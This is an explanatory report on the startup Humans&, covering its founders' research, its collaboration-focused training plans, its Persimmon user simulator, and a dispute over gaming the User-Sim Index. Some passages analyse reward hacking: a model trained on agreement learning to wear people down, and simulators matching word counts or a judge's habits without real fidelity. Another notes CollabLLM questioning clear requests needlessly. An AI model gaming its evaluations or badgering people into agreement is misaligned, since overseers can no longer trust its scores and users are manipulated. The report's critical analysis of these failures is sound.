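Peng's description of Anthropic was fair in substance. When the company released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it advertised that the model had stayed focused on complex tasks for more than 30 hours. The opening of Metz's article, reprinted in TelecomLive's *An AI startup says it wants to empower workers, not replace them*, goes further, saying Peng realised that Anthropic was trying to build technology that would systematically replace people at work. That wording is Metz's, and it is stronger than anything in the remarks Landymore quotes. Peng's quoted complaint was about what Anthropic chose to train for and boast about. A model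 that can work unattended for 30 hours might replace an employee, or it might do a tedious task for an employee who keeps the rest of the job.

Peng announced in May 2024 that she had started at Anthropic and would help make models safer. She worked on reinforcement learning and post-training for Claude 3.5 through 4.5, and at one point led national security evaluations. Metz describes her as part of a team that tried to stop the models from lying or harming users' mental health. She had first-hand knowledge of the work, but by January 2026 she also had a large financial interest in a company that presented itself as the alternative to Anthropic, so her criticism needs some support from other sources.

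Peng published several papers on people and AI systems making decisions together well before Humans& existed. In one experiment on hiring, participants read short biographies and guessed each candidate's occupation, with or without a model's suggestions. More accurate models made the participants more accurate, but some models reduced the bias in their joint decisions while others increased it. A developer who tested only the models could have missed these differences in bias.

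A later paper, *Completion ≠ Collaboration*, from October 2025, is closer to the company's pitch. The bibliography dblp lists Peng as one of its fourteen authors, and she was already starting Humans& at the time. The paper argues that developers judge agents too much by the finished product of a single request, although people often don't know exactly what they want until they have seen a few attempts. It proposes measuring how much more useful an agent becomes as the user puts in more effort. In its case studies and simulations, leading agents often did badly at this. For instance, an agent might produce a decent report at once but make poor use of the corrections that followed.

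### Noah Goodman and Georges Harik

Goodman trained as a mathematician, moved into cognitive science in 2005 and is now a professor of psychology and computer science at Stanford. In March 2024 he joined Google DeepMind part-time to work on AI safety and alignment, as he announced on X. His X profile lists DeepMind as a former employer but Stanford as a current one, so he gave up much less than Zelikman or Peng did to start the company.

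He explained his reasons in a post on launch day. He wrote that Humans& would bring people together and encourage the better side of human nature, and that "at a time of tumult and danger" the world needed a "humanist AI". Unlike Peng, he did not criticize his former laboratory.

Some of Goodman's research bears on the company's claim that the industry has neglected emotional intelligence. In 2024 he and his colleagues tested whether language models could work out how people would feel in short scenarios. His example on X was a partner who gets angry when given flowers. He called the models' performance "superhuman", meaning that in some conditions a model predicted the most common human answer better than the average participant did. This skill is useful for an assistant in a group chat, but recognising from a written scenario that someone is probably angry is much easier than knowing what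 to do about it.

Harik, Google's seventh employee, drafted the business plan for AdWords, which sells advertisements beside search results, according to Ramakrishnan. He also helped design the system that matches AdSense advertisements to web pages. He told the New York Times that "no one really accomplishes anything alone" and that teams build most of the things worth building. Harik also co-led the seed round and is the only founder who has helped turn a small technology company into a very large one.

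He has also done recent AI research. Felicis says he wrote a paper called Quiet-STaR with Zelikman and "several of their co-founders", but Goodman is the only other founder among the six authors listed on Zelikman's site. Still, three of the five founders had worked on the same research problem before they started the company.

### How STaR works

Language models often do better on hard questions if they write out their reasoning before answering, but few datasets contain such reasoning steps, and paying people to write them is slow and expensive. In 2022 Zelikman, Yuhuai Wu, Jesse Mu and Goodman published *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), which taught a model to reason using steps it wrote itself.

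The method needs a pretrained model, a large set of questions with known answers, and a handful of worked examples to show the model what reasoning looks like. It then runs in a loop:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. The program keeps the reasoning that led to a correct answer and discards the rest.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program reveals the correct answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads to it. If the model reaches the answer this time, the program keeps that reasoning too, but removes the hint.
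4. The program trains the original model on everything it has kept, and the loop starts again with the improved model.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is what someone could use to carry a small dog, and the choices include a basket, a swimming pool and a back garden. In a good attempt, the model writes that the answer must be something that can carry a dog and that baskets are made to hold things, so the answer is the basket. If the model chooses the swimming pool, the program gives it the correct answer and prompts it to explain why that answer is right.

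The hint lets the model also learn from questions it could not answer on its own. Removing the hint before training teaches the model to produce the reasoning without being told the answer. Each round starts again from the original model, which makes the model less likely to overfit to its own earlier writing.

STaR is a simple form of reinforcement learning that uses only the successful attempts and throws the failures away.

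The STaR paper reports results for GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. On a set of common-sense questions with five choices each, GPT-J scored 36.6 per cent when it was shown examples of reasoning. Training it to give answers without reasoning raised this to 60 per cent. Training it with STaR instead raised it to 72.5 per cent, almost the same as a version of GPT-3 about thirty times larger that had been trained on the answers alone. Without the hints, STaR reached 68.8 per cent. On school mathematics problems, which were much harder for so small a model, STaR scored 10.7 per cent, against 5.8 per cent for training on answers alone.

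The weakness is that the program checks the answer but not the reasoning. A model that guesses among five choices will be right a fifth of the time, and the reasoning it wrote before a correct guess goes into the training data even if it is nonsense. Hints make this worse, because a model that has been given the answer can write a justification that it would never have used to find it.

### From STaR to later reasoning models

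In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a similar model, and published its method, which relied heavily on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. As in STaR, each model writes its own reasoning, and training favours reasoning that reaches the right result.

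Goodman has enjoyed pointing this out. In November 2023, when reporters were writing about a secret OpenAI project called Q*, he joked that the star stood for Self-Taught Reasoner. Later, the day after OpenAI's Mark Chen congratulated DeepSeek on independently finding some of the core ideas behind o1, Goodman posted almost the same message, congratulating OpenAI on independently finding some of the core ideas behind STaR.

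Both posts were jokes by one of the paper's authors, and OpenAI has not published enough about o1's training for outsiders to trace its origins. STaR also had predecessors, including work on getting models to write out intermediate steps and on training game-playing programs with their own best moves. It is fair to call STaR one origin of the later reasoning models. On his site, Zelikman makes the narrower claim that no earlier paper had trained language models on reasoning they had written themselves in ordinary language. The more direct link is Zelikman himself, who went on to do this kind of training on a much larger scale for Grok 3.

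However, STaR is poorly suited to what Humans& wants to do, because it needs a known correct answer to check against in its second step and to reveal in its third. When four friends argue about where to go on holiday, there is no correct destination, and they may want different things. Even their agreement is an unreliable sign of success, because one of them may have given in to end the argument. A training program that counted every agreement as a success could teach the model to wear people down.

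### Reasoning without an answer key

Quiet-STaR, which Zelikman, Harik, Goodman and three others published in March 2024, trains a model on ordinary text, so it needs no answer key. The model generates a short private thought after each token and then predicts what comes next. Training compares several thoughts at the same point and reinforces those that made the real continuation more probable than the others did. Most thoughts make little difference, because most words are easy to predict, but a thought that recalls an earlier step in a proof can help a great deal.

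The method raised the score of Mistral 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, from 5.9 to 10.9 per cent in school mathematics and from 36.3 to 47.2 per cent on common-sense questions. The model was not trained on the test questions. The method takes a lot of computation because the model writes far more text than it reads.

If the text were a group chat, Quiet-STaR would reward thoughts that helped predict what a person wrote next. A user simulator has to make much the same prediction. This link between Quiet-STaR and the company's later work is an inference, although Felicis cites the paper as an early sign that the founders were onto something new.

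Ramakrishnan does claim a direct link for another part of Zelikman's research, his early work on user simulators. This probably refers to a 2023 paper on school reading tests. Test designers normally try out new questions on hundreds of pupils, which is slow. Zelikman and his colleagues trained a language model on past pupils' responses to predict how pupils would respond to questions they had never seen. They used these simulated responses to choose questions for a new test, then gave it to 234 real pupils. The scores correlated at 0.93 with those from a standard test written by experts.

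That is good evidence that a simulator can be useful when real people check the result at the end. But the pupils only judged whether short sentences were true or false. A simulated colleague in a long conversation can go wrong in far more ways and is much harder to check against real people.

### The rational speech act model

Goodman is best known in cognitive science for a mathematical account of how people understand more than the literal meaning of what they hear. He and Michael Frank introduced it in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012), and researchers now call it the rational speech act model. In this model, a speaker chooses words with a listener in mind, and the listener interprets them by considering why the speaker chose those words over others.

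Suppose a teacher says that some of the students passed an exam. Strictly, this is true even if all of them passed, but most people would conclude that some had failed. The model explains this in three stages, in which *w* is a possible state of the world and *u* is something the speaker could say:

- Literal listener: L₀(w | u) ∝ T(u, w) × P(w)
- Speaker: S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(α × (ln L₀(w | u) − C(u)))
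- Pragmatic listener: L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) × P(w)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be scaled to add up to 1. P(w) is how likely the listener thought state *w* was beforehand. T(u, w) is 1 if the words *u* are true in state *w* and 0 if they are false. C(u) is the effort of saying *u*. The rationality parameter, α, sets how strongly the speaker prefers more informative words.

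The exam example has two possible states, "not all" (some passed and some failed) and "all", each with a prior probability of 1/2. The teacher can say "some" or "all", neither word carries a penalty, and α is 1. Under the speaker's formula, the teacher then chooses each word in proportion to the probability that a literal listener, on hearing it, would give to the true state.

| | If not all passed | If all passed |
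|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's probability after "some" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Literal listener's probability after "all" | 0 | 1 |
| Chance that the teacher says "some" | 1 | 1/3 |
| Chance that the teacher says "all" | 0 | 2/3 |
| Pragmatic listener's probability after "some" | 3/4 | 1/4 |

If all the students passed, "some" has a weight of 1/2 and "all" has a weight of 1, so the teacher says "some" a third of the time. If not all passed, "all" is false, so the teacher has to say "some". Since the priors are equal, a pragmatic listener who hears "some" raises the probability of "not all" from 1/2 to 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3), or 3/4. The inference is stronger with a more careful speaker, and if α is 4 the probability rises to 17/18, about 94 per cent.

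The basic model has a known flaw. If the listener starts out 90 per cent sure that everyone passed, hearing "some" raises the probability of "not all" only from 10 to 19 per cent. Judith Degen, Michael Henry Tessler and Goodman showed in 2015 that people revise their beliefs more than this. Marbles nearly always sink, but people who hear that some of the marbles thrown into a pool sank stop believing that all of them probably did, and suspect that something is odd about these marbles. The researchers improved the model's fit by letting the listener doubt the usual assumptions.

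An assistant for groups needs this kind of inference all the time. If someone asks whether a report is ready and a colleague replies that the introduction is, the assistant should infer that the rest probably isn't. Peng worked on a related idea in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, which treats the features a person mentions when explaining a choice as evidence of what that person cares about.

Any connection between the rational speech act model and the Humans& systems is an inference from the founders' papers. The formulas are also hard to apply to open conversation, because the model needs a probability for each thing the speaker could have said. The teacher had two options, but a colleague could have written millions of different messages. A language model could suggest a few likely alternatives, or it could learn to interpret messages the same way from its training data, without the formulas.

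### Early researchers

Several of the early researchers at Humans& had also studied how models deal with people. In a 2023 study, Niloofar Mireshghallah, who works on privacy, and her colleagues gave models secrets and tested whether they kept them when they should. In situations where people would not have revealed private information, GPT-4 revealed it 39 per cent of the time and ChatGPT 57 per cent. One task was to write up a meeting without giving away a surprise party to the person it was for. An assistant that talks to people privately and also joins their group chats would often face that problem.

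Alexis Ross studies teaching. At MIT, she and Jacob Andreas tested whether a model can work out what a student has misunderstood and choose examples to correct it. She and Peng were also co-authors on *Completion ≠ Collaboration*. Diyi Yang, a Stanford computer scientist, studies language models in social settings and how people work with them. She was one of Zelikman's co-authors on the reading-test paper.

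The team's research fits the company's stated aims well, and much of it predates the company, which suggests that the emphasis on collaboration was not invented for investors. But most of these studies involved one person and one model, or short written scenarios, so they are much less applicable to groups of people who have known one another for years.

### Peng's departure

Peng left Humans& on 29 July 2026, six months after its launch and before it had released any systems. She was one of its five founders and the only one who had worked on post-training for Claude. She had also given the clearest public explanation of how the company differed from her previous laboratory.

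Her departure is weak evidence about the company's direction. Co-founders leave start-ups because of money, health, family, a better offer or disagreements over strategy, and the date alone doesn't make any of these more likely. Her departure also doesn't show that she had changed her mind about autonomy. If she went on to train autonomous agents at another large laboratory, that would be hard to reconcile with what she told the New York Times, while a return to research on human and AI teamwork would fit it well.

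The effect of her departure on the first products is also uncertain. She was at the company for most of the time it spent preparing them, so systems that appeared after she left may well include her work. Zelikman, whose research on reasoning and simulated users is closest to the company's training plans, was still chief executive.

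## The product plan announced in January 2026

In an interview for TechCrunch's *Humans& thinks coordination is the next frontier for AI*, two days after the launch, the founders gave their fullest account of what they meant to build. They said they were designing a model and a product together, both centred on communication. The result might replace Slack, a workplace chat program, or shared-document software such as Google Docs and Notion. Peng said the interface would change as the model improved. TechCrunch suspected that the company didn't yet know what the product was.

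TechCrunch's first report, *Humans&, a 'human-centric' AI startup founded by Anthropic, xAI, Google alums*, compared the planned software to an instant messaging app with AI. Johnivan (2026), in *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers*, described a slightly different product, an assistant blended into the text messages people already send to friends, family and colleagues.

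Zelikman's example was choosing a logo. Someone usually has to gather everyone in one room and get each camp to say what it wants, as the founders recalled doing for Humans& itself. Software of the kind he described might instead ask each colleague separately what is wrong with the drafts, retrieve the team's decision from a month ago to rule out blue, and offer the group two compromises. Taylor Sorensen, an early employee, wrote in *On joining humans&* (2026) that a properly trained AI could act as a disinterested third party that guides a discussion or helps a group reach consensus.

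The founders hinted at both business and consumer uses, and TechCrunch described customers ranging from a 10,000-person company to a family. A large company wants access controls and records of who decided what, while a family mostly wants something it can use without instructions. The promised release date was also vague. Trend Hunter's *Humans& Launches Long-Horizon Multi-Agent Models* (2026), a February article written with AI assistance, says the first product was due later that year. If that was the promise, Humans& kept it with its releases in October and November.

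### Why chatbots seldom ask before they answer

Zelikman told TechCrunch that chatbots constantly ask questions without understanding how valuable each question is. He said this happens because developers train models to give replies that users immediately like and that are likely to be correct.

The published measurements seem to contradict the first half of this. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o asked for clarification on only about 15 per cent of the ambiguous questions in one test. Both observations can be true, because chatbots often finish with an offer to do more but rarely wait to answer until they know what the user wants.

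Scoring each reply alone discourages models from asking questions. Suppose someone asks for help planning a team lunch. One reply lists three restaurants, and another asks about budgets and diets. A rater who sees only those two replies has good reason to prefer the list, because it looks like finished work. The question would improve the next reply, but the rater never sees that one. Training on many thousands of such comparisons makes the model less likely to ask. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found this effect in models trained on human preferences.

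Suppose reply A scores 1 now and nothing later, while reply B, the question, scores 0.2 now and 0.5 in each of the four following weeks, because the model can then use the team's preferences. A scores higher on the reply alone, by 1 to 0.2, but B scores higher over the whole period, by 2.2 to 1.

The result depends on how far ahead the developer looks. B has scored only 0.7 after one week and doesn't overtake A until the second. Engineers also commonly discount later scores, because distant results are less certain. If each week counts for half as much as the one before, B's total falls to about 0.67 and A is ahead again. B stays ahead only if each week counts for at least about two-thirds as much as the one before.

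### Long-horizon reinforcement learning

Long-horizon reinforcement learning, the first of the company's four technical aims, trains a model on totals like B's 2.2. This requires a later result worth measuring. *On joining humans&* suggests asking whether a system helped people reach their stated goals, and whether they still feel good about using it days later. Clicks and time spent are much easier to record, but Sorensen argues that they lead to the same problems as social media.

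It also needs a lot of data. Suppose that moods, deadlines and other unrelated events shift each later week's score up or down by about 1, independently from week to week. A developer would then need roughly 22 month-long histories of each reply to be reasonably confident that B was better, and that would settle only one choice between two replies. In his October 2025 interview with No Priors, Zelikman said collecting such data was difficult in the same way as studying slowly progressing diseases. Simulated users such as Persimmon, which Humans& built later, can supply the practice faster.

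*The Missing Piece*, a post apparently by the early employee Saurabh Shah, goes further by proposing to treat a person's entire history with an assistant as one long attempt. A failed conversation, which current training scores as zero, could then earn some credit if it turned up information that helped in a later one. The post concedes that training a large model on very long stretches of text is hard, partly because it takes a lot of computer memory.

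### Published evidence from CollabLLM

The best evidence available in January that this kind of training works came from outside the company. Researchers at Stanford, Microsoft and Georgia Tech built CollabLLM, which scores a reply by simulating the conversation that follows.

The model first drafts a reply. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then plays the user, with a goal that the first model can't see, and the two continue the conversation for a few turns. The program scores the whole conversation:

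score = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success compares the final result with a reference solution. The middle term penalizes making the user read and write too much, and λ sets the size of the penalty. An LLM judge rates interactivity from 0 to 1. The reply's reward is the average score over the simulated futures. Wu and colleagues used a small model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, and found that looking two turns ahead balanced results and computation well.

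One of their cases closely resembles the example of replies A and B. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A immediately provides code that also removes common words, which the user didn't request. Reply B asks which options the user wants. A judge of helpfulness preferred A. A test of the code gave both replies zero, since A's code was wrong and B had none. When the score included two or three future turns, B won easily, because the answers to its questions led to correct code.

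In simulated tests, CollabLLM did on average 18.5 per cent better at its tasks than the best untrained version and scored 46.3 per cent higher for interactivity. These are relative gains, some from a very low base. Accuracy on hard mathematics problems, for example, rose from 12.5 to 16.5 per cent.

The test with people is more persuasive. The researchers recruited 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each had at least eight exchanges with one of three unnamed assistants: the original model, the same model with instructions to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time people spent by 10.4 per cent. About 57 per cent of its users rated their document very good, against 39 per cent for the original.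 Instructions alone worked less well. People took longer with that assistant than with either of the others, and one participant complained that it kept asking the same questions.

The training also made the model more likely to ask needless questions. In the test of ambiguous questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification in 53 per cent of the cases that needed it, far more than GPT-4o. But it answered only 72 per cent of the clear questions directly, compared with 90 per cent for the original model. An assistant that needlessly questions more than a quarter of clear requests would soon annoy a busy team.

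Each conversation in CollabLLM involved one person and lasted about half an hour. Humans& wanted to train models to work with groups over weeks or months, so the study supports the direction of its plan more than the plan itself.

### Multi-agent reinforcement learning

Yuchen He told TechCrunch that Humans& would use long-horizon training and multi-agent reinforcement learning. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several participants, which can include both models and people, act in the same setting, and each one's results depend on what the others do. TechCrunch identifies He as a former OpenAI researcher, so the contributor of that name to the GPT-4 report is very probably the same person.

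The developer has to decide what counts as a good result for the group. Suppose three colleagues rate two logos out of ten. The first logo gets 9, 9 and 1, and the second gets 6 from everyone. The first has the higher average, 6.3 against 6, but one colleague strongly dislikes it. A model trained to maximize the average rating would favor the first logo, while one trained to maximize the lowest rating would favor the second. Neither rule is obviously right, and the founders did not tell TechCrunch which they preferred.

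Multi-agent training is also less stable than training one model alone. When several models learn together, each faces partners whose behaviour keeps changing, so a tactic that worked earlier in training may stop working. Developers can hold the partners fixed, but then the model may learn to handle only those partners. Training with varied simulated colleagues helps, provided they vary in the ways that real colleagues do.

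### Three places to keep a memory

"The model needs to remember things about itself, about you," Yuchen He told TechCrunch. Engineers can give a model memory in several ways, and the company did not commit to any of them in its January statements.

The simplest is the context, the text that a model reads each time it writes a reply. If a colleague wrote an hour ago that the logo must work in black and white, the model can use that as long as the message is still in the context. But the context has a maximum length, reading a long one costs more, and a new conversation starts with an empty one.

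An outside store keeps notes in files or a database, and a program copies the relevant ones into the context when the model needs them. People can read, correct or delete the notes. In a group, the program can also withhold one person's private notes from everyone else. The weak point is retrieval, since the model can't use a note that the program fails to find. Training can help with this. *Memex(RL) and the Memory We Already Run* (2026) describes an agent from the consulting firm Accenture that learned to keep a short summary in its context and fetch the details from a store. Its success rate on long tasks rose from 24.2 to 85.6 per cent, and the maximum amount of text in its context fell by about 43 per cent.

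The third method changes the model's parameters by training it on past exchanges. The model then doesn't need to look up notes, and it may pick up habits that people can't easily put into words. *The Missing Piece* gives the example of asking ChatGPT not to be "cringey", which may not reduce its use of emojis, because not everyone finds emojis cringey. But new training can erase older knowledge, and keeping separate parameters for every user is expensive. Removing one person's secret from the parameters is also much harder than deleting a note. The post leaves open which method will work best over long periods.

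### User understanding

Memory might record that a colleague rejected a blue logo. User understanding means working out why and what that colleague would probably accept instead. This requires evidence about the person's goals and knowledge, and a way to check whether the model's guesses are right.

*STaR-GATE*, which Goodman co-wrote, shows one way to train this. The researchers gave a simulated user a hidden persona, then had a small model ask it questions before attempting a task such as recommending a pasta recipe. GPT-4, which could see the persona, wrote an ideal answer. The researchers scored each conversation by log *p*(*g* | *t*, *s*), where *p* is the original model's probability of the ideal answer *g*, given the task *t* and the conversation *s*. A question about diet raises the score if the user's reply makes the ideal recipe more probable. For each task and persona, they ran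 ten conversations and trained the model on the highest-scoring one.

After two rounds of training, the model's answers beat the original's on 72 per cent of tasks. Training on questions alone made the model worse at answering, so Andukuri and colleagues also trained it on its own replies to the best conversations. As a check, they swapped in answers from the wrong persona. The ideal answer still became more probable over the rounds of training, but by much less. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning about the particular user, although that user was also a language model.

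### Whether established firms could do the same

The main concern in January was that bigger companies could add memory and group features to their existing models. TechCrunch pointed to Anthropic's Claude Cowork, a tool for office work, and to Gemini, which Google had already built into its email and document software. *The $480M Bet On Collaborative AI*, a March newsletter from Roko's Basilisk, asked whether businesses would adopt a start-up's platform or wait for similar features in software they already paid for. According to the newsletter, Humans& believed that a model trained to coordinate people was fundamentally different from a general model with memory attached.

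CollabLLM gives this reply some support, since training a model achieved more than giving the same model instructions. But a much larger model might follow the instructions better, and a large company could also do the training. Microsoft employees helped write the CollabLLM paper. Microsoft's chief scientist, Teevan, says in an undated post, *From One to Many*, that the company is investing in models trained for group collaboration. Microsoft has also described a method for letting agents reflect on their mistakes, intended partly for social tasks that are hard to score.

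TechCrunch wrote that Humans& was designing a new model architecture, which would be harder to copy, but a competitor could pursue all four aims with an ordinary chat model. Humans& might still have an advantage if its researchers were better at this training, or if the big companies cared more about autonomous agents.

The company also wanted to own the software people collaborate in, rather than supply a model that plugs into other companies' tools. Owning it would give Humans& the long records of group work that its training needs, but whole groups would have to switch. If six friends each independently have a 70 per cent chance of installing a new app, the chance that all six install it is about 12 per cent. Boba, the assistant Humans& released in the autumn, avoids much of this problem because people can add it to a group chat.

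## Persimmon, the model that imitates users

Humans& presented Persimmon, its user simulator, in early October 2026. The company needed one before it could train a collaborator, because real people are too slow for the kind of training it had described in January.

Suppose a training run needs 100,000 conversations of half an hour each, about the length of those in the CollabLLM study. With one person in each conversation, that is 50,000 hours, or 25 people working full time for a year. With six people in each, it would take 150 people. Hiring more people would not shorten conversations that are meant to last a month.

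People also can't repeat a situation exactly, which is a problem because reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same one. A colleague who has already rejected one compromise about the logo will hear the next one differently, but developers can rewind a simulator to the same message as often as they like.

### Why assistants play people badly

The obvious shortcut is to tell an ordinary chat model to pretend to be a user, as the CollabLLM researchers did with GPT-4o-mini. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works on τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks in which an AI agent handles flight bookings and shop orders. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks, then had 31 models play the same customers with the same agent.

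The models were wordier and more polite than the people. About 29 per cent of the human messages had three words or fewer, against 1 per cent of GPT-4o's. Words such as "please" or "thanks" appeared in 49 per cent of GPT-4o's messages and 15 per cent of the human ones. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while GPT-4o tended to suggest another approach.

In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. The agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The human customer answered "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later wasn't sure which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same details in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It then confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message, and finished in three turns, compared with eight for the human.

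Simulated customers who behave like this make an agent look better than it is. The agent in the study succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. The effect on training could be worse, because an assistant may not learn to ask questions if its users always state everything at the start.

Medical simulators have the same fault. *Patients With Personality* (Schlager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a doctor asks what brings the patient in. A typical simulated patient reports 3.3 hours of chest pain, two drugs and the age at which his father died. The researchers' own simulator replies "My chest hurts!" and gives the rest only when the doctor asks.

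The likely cause is the habits that chat models pick up in post-training, which instructions don't easily remove. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as they wanted, but it expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, used even more dashes, and resembled people less overall. They tested only one prompt, on 50 tasks, so a different prompt might do better.

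*User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026), a Berkeley dissertation, treats imitating users as a different problem from building an assistant. Kang argues for starting with a pretrained model without post-training, since hundreds of millions of different people wrote its training text. Post-training narrows that variety towards one well-behaved character.

The lack of variety is easy to miss because an average can hide it. If half of all customers are curt and half are chatty, a model that is always moderately talkative matches the average without resembling any of them. To detect this, *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) sorts behaviour into clusters and compares how real and simulated users are spread across them.

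### Ways to train a simulator

Developers can instead train a model specifically to play the user. The simplest method uses records of real conversations to train the model to write the user's messages rather than the assistant's replies. This isn't enough by itself. UserLM-8B, a model of this type, scored 62.0 out of 100 for overall resemblance in the study by Zhou and colleagues, below GPT-4o at 71.2. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent instead of playing the user.

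Later attempts did better. *OdysSim* (2026) describes an eight-billion-parameter simulator made by further training an open-weight chat model, Qwen3-8B-Instruct, on human behaviour. It nearly matched people in how it reacted to errors, although its developers had not trained it on that test. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that its own nine-billion-parameter simulator scored 80.17 on a version of the same index, about level with the OdysSim model at 80.44 and ahead of GPT-5.5 at 76.69. A small model with the right training can evidently imitate customers better than a much larger general one.

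The published test scores for Persimmon don't show which of these approaches Humans& took, or whose conversations it trained the model on. The training data matters more for Humans& than for most developers of simulators, because the usual public chat logs record one person talking to one assistant. They don't show how colleagues interrupt each other or let a subject drop.

### The Multi-User Turing Test

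Humans& tested Persimmon with what it calls the Multi-User Turing Test. In Alan Turing's original proposal, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the company's version, the judge bases the decision on eight turns of conversation. Persimmon passed for the person 18 per cent of the time, and a stronger version, Persimmon Ultra, did so 48 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected if the judge were guessing.

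The company chose or trained the judge, so the result is only as reliable as the judge. A judge that missed some obvious sign of machine writing would give Ultra the same 48 per cent. The risk is greater if the developers used the judge, or a similar one, to improve the model, because the model could then have learned to avoid whatever the judge detects.

Humans& has not disclosed how many conversations it tested or the uncertainty in its figures, and no one has independently replicated the result. The margin of error on Ultra's score would be about 10 percentage points either way with 100 independent comparisons, and about 3 with 1,000. Distinguishing 48 per cent from 50 would take roughly 2,400. But the gap between the two versions is large enough that even 100 comparisons of each would show that Ultra did better with this judge.

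Eight turns is also short for a company that wants to train models on weeks of group work, because small signs add up and a simulator that does well over eight turns can still be easy to spot after a week. Suppose a judge can identify the model from a single message 60 per cent of the time, and goes with the majority of its verdicts. The judge would be right about 71 per cent of the time after eight independent messages, and more than 90 per cent of the time after 50.

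*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with human judges. Each judge talked for five minutes with a person and a system at the same time, then chose which one was human. Judges chose GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, compared with 23 per cent for ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, the models did much worse without the persona instructions.

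GPT-4.5 scored 73 per cent because it matched the judges' mistaken idea of what people sound like. The persona prompt worked here, though a prompt with a similar purpose failed in the customer service study, because the two studies set different goals. Jones and Bergen's model had to convince one person at a time, while the simulated customers had to behave, as a group, like real customers.

Training an assistant requires the second kind of imitation. A simulator that always played the same convincing, good-humoured colleague could pass every Turing test and still leave the assistant unprepared for a sulky colleague. The Multi-User Turing Test can detect a simulator that sounds like a machine, but a high score doesn't show that the simulator covers the range of people an assistant will meet.

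### What extra computation adds

Ultra's advantage comes from extra computation when it responds. A model can use it to reason privately before writing, as in the founders' earlier work on Quiet-STaR. For example, it might infer that the colleague it is imitating is tired and has already answered the question, and then write "see above" where a quicker model would write a paragraph.

Another common technique is to write several drafts and keep the most convincing. As a rough illustration, suppose each attempt by the standard model has an independent 18 per cent chance of passing, and a perfect selector picks out any attempt that would pass. Three attempts would then give a 45 per cent chance of success and four would give 55 per cent. Ultra's score falls between the two. A real selector makes mistakes, so it would need more attempts. If it favours the same features as the judge, some of the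 improvement will also disappear when a different judge is used.

If the extra computation makes a simulated person four times as expensive to run, the same budget covers a quarter as many practice conversations. A developer might reasonably use the cheaper version for most of the training and save the better one for checking the results.

### The dispute over the User-Sim Index

A claim that a "user model" had scored 95 per cent on the User-Sim Index, the measure used in the customer service study, led to a dispute in October 2026. Zelikman argued that a measure built on surface statistics can be gamed. The way Zhou and colleagues constructed the index largely supports him.

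The index is the average of six scores out of 100. Four compare the behaviour of real and simulated customers: how they write, how they give out information, how they ask for clarification and how they react to errors. The fifth compares how often the agent succeeds with each, and the sixth compares the ratings that people and models give the agent afterwards. The four behavioural scores come from counting words and matching patterns in the text. For each count, with *M* as the model's figure and *H* as the human one, the formula is:

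score = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) ÷ (*M* + *H*)

GPT-4o was polite in 49 per cent of its messages and people were polite in 15.3 per cent of theirs, which gives a score of about 48. Very short messages made up 1 per cent of GPT-4o's messages and 29 per cent of people's, which gives a score of about 7. A program could raise both scores to 100 without understanding anything, by sending a three-word message 29 per cent of the time and inserting "please" into 15.3 per cent of its messages. It could match every other count on the list in the same way.

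Such a program would be talking nonsense, so the agent would presumably never complete its task, but the program would still score well. People succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time, so a success rate of zero would still get 36.4 points for outcomes. With four perfect behavioural scores, the program would average 87 on the index used in *MIMESIS*, a five-part version that leaves out the ratings. The best trained simulators in that paper scored about 80.

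A score of 95 is also suspicious because separate groups of people scored only 92.7 when Zhou and colleagues compared them with one another. The best rating score of any model in the study was 78.3. A simulator with that score would have to average 98.3 on the other five parts to reach 95 overall, and the groups of people didn't match one another that closely on any of those parts. A model that matches published averages better than real people do has probably learned the averages, although a few points could also come from using the five-part version.

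Zhou and colleagues had already conceded much of this in their paper. They describe the word counts as transparent indicators that don't capture full meaning, and the index as a summary that can't replace its components. They also admit that their measure of error reactions counts any sign of frustration, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. As a safeguard, they recommend using one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and another set, with different people and tasks, to test it. They checked one finding with a separate model trained to recognise formal writing. It classed 70 per cent of a simulator's messages as formal, against 52 per cent of people's, so the difference in style isn't just punctuation.

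Their defence is reasonable for a diagnostic tool. A simulator that says "please" three times as often as customers do has a real fault, and anyone can check the count. A good score is much weaker evidence, especially once developers compete for it. Zelikman's objection also applies to his own company's test, since a model can learn a judge's habits just as it can learn a list of word frequencies. A competent judge reading the whole conversation should at least notice nonsense, but outsiders can't inspect the judge the way they can inspect the index's formula.

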